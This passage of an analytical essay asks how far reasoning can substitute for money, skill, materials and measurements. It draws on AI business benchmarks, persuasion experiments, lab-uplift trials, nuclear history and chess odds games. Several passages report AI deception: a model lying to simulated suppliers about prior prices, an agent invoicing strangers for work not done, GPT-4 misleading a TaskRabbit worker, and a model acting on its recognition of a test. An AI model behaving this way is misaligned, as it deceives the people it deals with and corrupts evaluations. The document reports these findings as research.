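The analysis was partly at fault, since the models underestimated how closely the bets were linked. Better analysis would have shown the partners that they should borrow less or keep the $2.7 billion. It could also have shown them how large a reserve they needed, but they would still have needed the money to fund it.

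### AI agents that start with a small sum

An AI system that could earn money could start with a little and use its earnings to buy what it lacked, including other people's labour. Several groups have tested whether agents can do this by giving them real or simulated businesses to run.

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents over long periods, let Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco. According to IntuitionLabs, Claude lost money in the experiment, called Project Vend, partly because customers talked it into discounts. Futurism reports that in a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, an agent began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and went broke after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock.

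Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model has $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and refunds. GPT-6 Astra has the best average, $15,515, or 31 times its starting capital. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

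General ability doesn't guarantee a good score. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a broad index of AI ability, came 12th in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognised the test, remembered the paper that describes it and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its score may therefore reflect its suspicions more than its business ability.

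Other models earned some of their money by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old supplier had charged the lower amounts. The suppliers were simulated, so the new one could not call the old one to check, or sue.

Real customers have been much harder to win. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app, a computer and $350. After 24 hours, it had five new users, no revenue and $250.50 left. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300 and 72 hours. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. One model billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. The agents spent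 about $360 on transactions. Their reasoning cost another $2,800, which was more than the $2,100 they had been given in total.

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of the models. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent the least.

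Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. It spent heavily on advertising and turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have risen from $698 to about $1,640. The increase would have nearly covered its total loss of $1,013, before counting the cost of the model and of filling the extra orders. That is fairly close to breaking even, especially for businesses three days old.

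Longer trials haven't yet gone better. Andon Labs also gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, according to *World's first AI store manager*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays that by September the shop was losing money fast and had hardly any customers.

There is little public evidence of AI agents making a profit outside such tests. In the best-known case, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Its followers then sent it a joke cryptocurrency that was briefly worth more than $1 million. The money came from gifts and a speculative craze, the chatbot had a human handler, and the result would be hard to repeat. Many businesses profit from AI, but people supply the customers, the reputation and much of the judgement. Someone with a profitable autonomous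 agent might keep quiet about it to avoid attracting competitors, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that such agents don't exist.

### Persuading people to pay

Truth Terminal's gifts are a crude example of AI persuasion, and there is now much better evidence of how well it works. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, or a control conversation about something unrelated. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

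Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. In earlier experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true. So the AI could give people far more material than the debaters could, but it may not have reasoned any better.

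The money was real, but it was a very small bonus that the researchers had just handed out. People may be much less willing to part with their savings. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of the earlier conversations.

The donors had also agreed to take part in a paid study, so the AI didn't have to find them or get them to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without a guaranteed audience. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for whatever they liked. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by about 1 percentage point, which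 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though there was a small shift on a broader measure of opinion. Support moved by 21 points in another group, whose members each had a single openly persuasive conversation.

The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added features to bring up economic topics. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings got more than twice as many of these arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is apparently much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

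Velez and colleagues studied opinions, and it is uncertain whether their findings extend to raising money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes, but again among people who had agreed to talk. For a system trying to raise money, attention is probably the scarce input. If one stranger in 100 would give a chatbot ten minutes, a gain of 21.3 pence per conversation becomes about a fifth of a penny per stranger approached. The agents that sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing also had trouble getting strangers' attention.

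### What the reasoning costs

If Claude's replies to donors were as long as the ones about politics, generating them would have cost a few pence per donor at list prices, well below the extra 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour for the study, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation.

Difficult work costs far more. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 averages $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on the tests behind the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Long programming jobs can cost even more. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting took about 71 hours and $1,575 to attempt 30 tasks and solved 40% of them. That is about $52 per attempt, or $131 per solved task. Short jobs are much cheaper. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs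 on small web-programming tasks for $75 in total, or about $1.30 per success.

Paying for machine reasoning makes sense when

$$p\,s>c+v$$

where p is the chance of success, s is what a success saves, c is the cost of the attempt and v is the cost of checking the result. For the Android tasks, p is 0.4 and c is about $52, so each solution has to save at least $131 even if checking is free. A programmer who costs $100 an hour would have to need about 80 minutes or more for the same job.

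Checking a model's work usually costs money. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Someone therefore has to review the results, which can easily cost more than the tokens.

The same test applies to the extra cost of a better model. A year of Vending-Bench costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra makes $1,087 more on average, which leaves it $381 ahead after the extra $706 in fees, but that lead is smaller than the margin of error. On a machine with a tenth of the sales, Astra's extra earnings would be about $109, but the extra fees might be nearly as high as before because the model would still have to write the emails and plan the orders.

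This is why it is hard for small businesses to recoup the price of expensive models. Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Expensive reasoning is easier to justify when one answer affects a lot of spending, as in the design of a training run, or when many people can reuse the answer.

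Reasoning is getting cheaper, so some of these figures will soon be out of date. On Kryukov and Petrov's programming tasks, Fable 5 cost $146, while its successor cost half as much and had one more success. But even if Mona's reasoning were free, the café would be unlikely to cover its rent with fewer than ten sales a day.

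## Reasoning without physical access

Mona, the AI agent in charge of the Stockholm café, can order beans and set prices, but people have to make the coffee. A reasoner that can't touch anything lacks several inputs at once. Growing tomatoes, for example, takes materials such as seeds and soil, some skill in pruning, measurements (even if only from looking at the leaves), and a wait until summer. A good book can teach some of the pruning and help the gardener waste less seed, but it can't make the tomatoes ripen sooner.

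### What the circuit diagram left out

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. It was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building it spread to seven British laboratories. He interviewed physicists at all seven and at five laboratories in North America.

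Nobody interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and plenty of written material was available by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff moving between them. Some needed several visits. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

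Collins explained this by tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing or watching others and find hard to put into words. He thinks all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules, some of which may be impossible to write down even in principle. For instance, someone who solves equations has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and no textbook lists every such rule.

He later gave Physics Today a more practical example. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to an electrode, but not how far apart they should be. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. A physicist who had visited another laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built the same one.

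But "keep this lead short" is easy to put into words. The early builders left it out because they didn't know it mattered. One of them told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Others left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to prove success but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So some of what looked like tacit knowledge was missing information that the builders could have supplied if they had understood their lasers better or been more willing to share.

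Some of the advice was also too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. A third shaped them roughly with a file and an American one used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins also accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

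A lack of tacit knowledge can cause long delays. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat. Collins attributes the delay partly to skills they lacked. He stresses personal contact, both for passing on such skills and for helping scientists decide whose results to trust.

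### A patient adviser

If experts could put much of this knowledge into words when asked the right question, an AI adviser that is always available for questions might supply it. Models do very well on question-based tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on problems that come up during laboratory work. Non-experts with a model also had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult biological procedure as those with only the internet.

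The largest public test of whether LLMs help people do laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

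Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and told them the goal of each task, but gave no instructions. Participants worked alone, had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

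The three core tasks in the process were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. So few people succeeded that AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

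Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single model. That fits Collins's account, since a video can show how someone handles cells. The relative difficulty of the tasks fits it less well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle to grow cells, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells sterile and judge their health by eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Far fewer people than expected completed the DNA task, where they had to work out from genetic sequences which pieces to use. Working this out is mostly reasoning, and the models often got it wrong.

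*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and reached a similar conclusion. (Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with the tools they had before.) The 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

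The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed about whether good advice can replace a teacher, because many participants didn't get good advice. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with current models. Those models would probably help more, but a participant who chooses the right DNA still has to handle it properly and then produce the virus.

In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors suggests running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. He also thinks trials may understate what AI can do, because people take time to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. But practice may not fully solve this, since participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute found in its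 own studies that heavier users did better, though they may simply have been more determined.

AI gave novices a clearer advantage on biology tasks they could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The studies tested different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but professionals report a similar difference. A September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

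### A bomb on paper

Someone with perfect instructions and the skill to follow them still needs materials. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret project to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon from public information. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of countries would acquire nuclear weapons after the first four. National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has declassified about the project.

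The laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret by raising an eyebrow or looking surprised. (Collins's physicists had depended on exactly this kind of personal contact.)

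The physicists used reasoning in place of secret information and produced a design after about three years of part-time work. The laboratory judged it credible, and one of its weapon designers told them that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Unlike the wartime scientists, they could draw on a body of published research and knew that a bomb was possible. The same designer also placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

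Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment didn't test whether the physicists could have made it or obtained the material for it. According to an estimate in an appendix to their report, plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The design had taken about three person-years. The National Security Archive says access to the material is still the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

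The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a similar imbalance. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.9 billion the project had spent by the end of 1945. About 80% went on plants to produce fissile material, which sustains the nuclear chain reaction. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4%, and other research and development for another 4%. The itemised costs, which Brookings also publishes, imply that the project would still have cost over 92% as much if all that design and research had been free.

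Better reasoning could have saved more than this suggests, because engineers also had to design the plants, and some of the money paid for backups because planners didn't know what would work. The project spent $27 million, about 1% of the total, on plants for a material that it needed only if its first choice for the reactors failed. Planners who had known that the first choice would work could have saved that money, but they would still have had to build factories.

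Wellerstein thinks this explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. Its scientists made some mistakes, but their understanding was not far behind. Germany never turned its research into an industrial programme. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

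### Measurements that somebody has to make

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, relies on past laboratory measurements, though it may look like a case of reasoning replacing them. By 2022 it had predicted more than 200 million structures, and working out just one in the laboratory can take months or years. But such systems learn from large databases, as Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures that researchers had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. Measuring them again would cost $17 billion at $100,000 each, a rough estimate that the archive has used.

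AlphaFold reduced the need for measurements, producing more than a thousand predictions for every structure in its training data. That data also reduced the reasoning required. Physics largely determines how a protein folds, so in principle a computer could calculate its shape without having seen any others. For most proteins that calculation takes far too much computation, and DeepMind needed less because AlphaFold learned from known structures.

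A database can't help with something nobody thought to record. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1849. Farr found that fewer people died on higher ground and blamed bad air, which he thought collected in low places. The real reason was that low-lying districts were closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak. Djajadikerta argues that it couldn't have thought of a microbe in the water, because the records contained no such variable.

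That is true of a system that only looks for patterns in Farr's tables. John Snow, another London doctor, reasoned that cholera must come from something people swallowed, because it attacked the gut first. Doctors were not yet convinced that a microbe caused the disease. Through reasoning, Snow worked out that he needed to know which company supplied each house with water. The records didn't include this, so he later had to go from house to house to find out.

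Automated laboratories try to speed up this cycle. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. A 2025 review by Keith Brown and colleagues at Boston University found that these laboratories typically needed about a sixth as many experiments to reach a given result as a simpler method, such as random choice. The saving is presumably smaller compared with a good chemist, who doesn't choose experiments at random.

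In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with an automated laboratory, reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. GPT-5 proposed the experiments, and Ginkgo's robots ran more than 36,000 reactions. No human team worked on the same problem, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 needed fewer experiments than people would have. Its advantage may have been that it could plan and interpret so many.

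People usually decide in advance what such a laboratory can do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes two early robot scientists, Adam and Eve. Adam chose among experiments on how cells grow, and Eve chose compounds to test, both from options their designers had specified. Thinking up a new kind of observation, as Snow did, is harder, and the survey treats it as a separate ability.

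AI agents still have trouble deciding what to do next, even when people have already run the earlier experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave each agent the evidence the scientists had at the time and compared the agent's choice with what the laboratory did, on 20 to 22 criteria per decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, although Opus took 35 minutes on a typical task and Astra took 5.

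The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so better training might improve their choices fairly quickly. The laboratories' own decisions may not always have been the best, and an agent that chose a good alternative would still lose marks.

Interpreting results is also harder in a laboratory than in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so they can leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that researchers deal with every day.

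### Waiting for patients

Clinical trials require measurements from patients, and they take time because a drug's effects can be slow to appear. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical regulation, argues that AI will make this wait matter more. She estimates that trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. Faster laboratory research would not change that. She also considers human data irreplaceable, including for training better models.

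Her broadest evidence is that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen for decades, even though scientific tools have become much more powerful. She also mentions "baby KJ", an infant whose doctors saved him with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. Scientists know how to do the same for other children, but high manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make this difficult.

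Better reasoning could supply better drugs, so that fewer fail in trials, but each successful drug would still have to go through its own trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI doubled that share, companies would need to test five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten, which would save a great deal of money.

A more effective drug can also need a smaller trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of evidence, the number of patients needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

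$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^{2}}$$

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results normally vary. Doubling the effect reduces the number of patients to a quarter. Suppose a trial enrols 20 patients a month and follows each for a year. At d = 0.25 it needs 512 patients and takes about 38 months. At d = 0.5 it needs 128 patients and takes about 18 months. However good the drug is, this trial can't take less than the year of follow-up.

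Detecting rare side effects requires large trials, even when a drug's benefit is obvious. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An AI system that understood the body well enough might predict the side effect, but regulators would need a long record of its predictions being confirmed in patients before they relied on it.

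Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring something that changes early, such as a tumour's size instead of the patient's survival. This works only if a treatment's effect on the early sign predicts its effect on the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these were more likely to die. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But a trial reported in 1989 found that patients taking two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

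Teslo's own evidence gives the reply some support. She notes that the fall in drugs per dollar has eased over the past decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work. Companies have also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence, and this is another reason for the change. Better reasoning about drug candidates seems to help, though its share of the improvement is uncertain.

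Covid vaccines show how much measures other than better design can shorten the wait. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Design took less than 1% of those eleven months, so a perfect designer would have saved almost no time. The process still took far less than seven years because governments paid companies to prepare for production before the trial results were in, and because the virus spread so fast that enough people in the trials caught it within months. Trials for a slow disease would not get enough cases that quickly.

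This supports Teslo's case for reforming trials more than it supports the claim that intelligence can replace them. Someone from an AI laboratory told her that AI will soon be persuasive enough to overcome the political obstacles. That could lead to faster rules, but the evidence for it is limited, since AI has been most persuasive with people who had agreed to a conversation. Even if AI fully persuaded regulators, they would still want to see what happens to the patients.

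### Other people's hands

Some laboratories in Collins's study found easier ways around missing skill. One in Britain failed to build its laser and bought one from Canada. Others brought in someone who knew how to build the laser, so nobody had to write the skill down. An AI system could similarly hire a skilled technician. The novices in the 2025 trial had nobody to ask, so their results are weak evidence of how well AI could direct people who already know the work.

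Robots are the other substitute, and they already do some tasks well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites three experiments in which programs written by an OpenAI model correctly directed a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. That kind of robot works in a tidy, fixed space. General-purpose robots are much less reliable, and a human operator usually still does the hands-on work. *LabVLA* (2026), which trains a robot to follow laboratory instructions, tests it mostly in simulation and on only four tasks with a real arm. It notes that real laboratories add contamination, varying chemicals and equipment that drifts out of adjustment.

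Remote laboratories combine robots with staff who look after them. Customers send instructions over the internet and receive data, so a reasoner anywhere can run experiments. Ginkgo's work with GPT-5 is the clearest evidence of an AI system using a remote laboratory at scale. The project had a willing partner and people to prepare the materials, which an AI system acting on its own would have to arrange and pay for.

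There is some evidence of AI systems hiring people too. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher operated the website for it. Luna, the agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a San Francisco shop, hired people to work there. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened so that AI agents could pay people for physical tasks. Many people signed up, but a *Wired* reporter who offered his services found mostly publicity jobs for AI companies and earned nothing.

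These cases show that AI systems can find people willing to do simple jobs. They say much less about skilled work, where the person giving instructions has to notice when something has gone wrong. A technician might see that a lead is too long or that the cells look unhealthy and mention it without being asked. Someone hired online for an hour probably wouldn't, and an agent that receives only a short written report might have no way to know that anything was wrong.

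Hiring also leaves the other shortages in place. A contract laboratory can supply equipment and often ordinary materials, and it can run many experiments at once. But it can refuse work that looks dangerous, and it can't shorten a year-long trial to a month. For an AI system with money and a legitimate project, practical skill is therefore probably the easiest of the four inputs to acquire, even though it is one of the hardest to learn from text.

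## Contests in which the cleverer side starts with less

In a war, a lawsuit or a game, reasoning can sometimes make up for a shortage that it couldn't make up for in production, because an opponent can make mistakes. A general with half as many soldiers as the enemy only has to do better than the other general, who may send most of his army to the wrong valley. A farmer with half the usual seed has no opponent and has to get twice as much from each seed to bring in a normal harvest. Similarly, a trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, however clever the researchers are, because there is nobody to outwit.

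In chess, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly from then on. A player in a lost position can't avoid losing unless the opponent makes a mistake. In Kaufman's forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Graham Laight writes that programs that start a game with pieces missing "cannot win, or even draw" without a human blunder. But a strong player can make blunders more likely by complicating the position and making the game last longer.

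### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players call it "giving odds" when the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. This makes chess unusually good for measuring how much skill can offset, because players also have ratings. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker one's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

Under chess's Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% of the available points. titotal, the physicist who investigated the falling apple, is rated roughly 1100, and Stockfish 14, a leading chess program, is rated about 3549. At that gap, titotal would win about one ordinary game in 1.3 million.

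For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal played against the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Without its queen, Stockfish won one game in ten. Without its two bishops, it won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won nearly every game, and titotal needed about 50 games to win once. With only a knight missing, it won every game.

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, titotal began the queen games with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. Skill needs some resources to work with, even in a contest.

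Extra pieces are also worth more to a better player. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one makes little difference.

titotal was replying to the argument that nobody can expect to beat a far superior opponent, so the details of the fight don't matter. The experiment refutes that as a general rule. However, it says less about how large an advantage the weaker player needs, because Stockfish's developers didn't build it to play without a queen.

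### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish assumes that its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses on that assumption, so it tends to pick the one that delays defeat longest. A human opponent may find that move easy to answer, and a riskier move that loses faster against perfect play could work much better.

Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, to take such risks. Their first version used a setting called contempt, which makes the program choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. In March 2024 it played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights and lost the match, with two wins, six losses and two draws. The developers then retrained the network on games against a program that imitated strong human players, as Marcogio9 (2024) describes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. The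 new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws.

That December it played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives separate results for the games in which the human had three minutes plus two seconds a move. In these, Navara won four, drew one and lost one, while Liang won none, drew four and lost six. The handicap was the same, so most of the change probably came from the new network. But the network had been retrained both on how people go wrong and on how to play without a knight, so these results don't separate the two effects.

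Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, comes closer to separating them by changing the way the program searches. Before each move, Leela explores possible continuations. In an ordinary search, it gives more and more weight to the opponent's best replies as it discovers them. With a long enough search, it therefore ends up preparing for replies that no human would find. Joshi's version looks briefly at the opponent's options, then stops updating how likely each one is, while it continues to improve its own moves. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, the two versions won the following shares of their games:

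| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Opponent's expected replies held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Increasing the ordinary search from 800 positions to 20,000 made the results worse, because all the extra search went into answering an opponent unlike the real one. With a more realistic model of the opponent, the same increase raised the win rate from 58% to 82%. The new model also added about 150 rating points to the programs' results against people online.

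The model of the opponent also has to be roughly right. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that the program has no information about who its opponent is or how much time they have. Benjamin, a former US champion, had an hour for each game and saw further than the developers had assumed, so they raised the search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000. The results improved, though Kaufman admits that luck may have contributed.

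The grandmaster Matthew Sadler similarly writes that in these games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension, even if that means sacrificing more pawns when already behind.

### A rook down in Jerusalem

On November 29, 2025, strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem played the chess engine Leela Chess Zero for prize money. In 31 of the games, Leela started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of these 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the rating formula, a player starting with all the pieces would need a rating of about 2321 to be expected to score as well.

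Few of the people who lost to Leela made an obvious blunder. The chess website Lichess scores how closely a player's moves match a strong program's choices. Nobody who scored below 97% beat Leela, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess, a human rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela playing without a rook, and a human rated about 2600 would be an even match for it without a knight. The first figure is higher than the measured 2321, perhaps because many of the players were teenagers whose ratings hadn't caught up with their ability. The second is less certain because only two of the Jerusalem games were at knight odds. In fast chess, most people lose even when Leela starts without its queen, and a player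 needs to be close to international master strength to break even. titotal was right that some handicaps are too big to overcome, but better programs can now overcome much bigger ones than before.

Having more time to think helped the humans a lot. In blitz games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela played without a rook against some of the world's top 50 players and had a performance rating of 2909. That is nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games in Jerusalem, a gap at which the weaker player should score only about 3%. About 500 of those points are the usual difference between how well people play blitz and slow chess. The other 100 may be an effect of the handicap, but the two groups of players were so different that it could easily be chance.

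Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz chess players in the world, lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela when it started without a knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, and that the bigger handicap helped him less than expected.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and credited his success to earlier practice against Leela, so people can also learn how to use an advantage.

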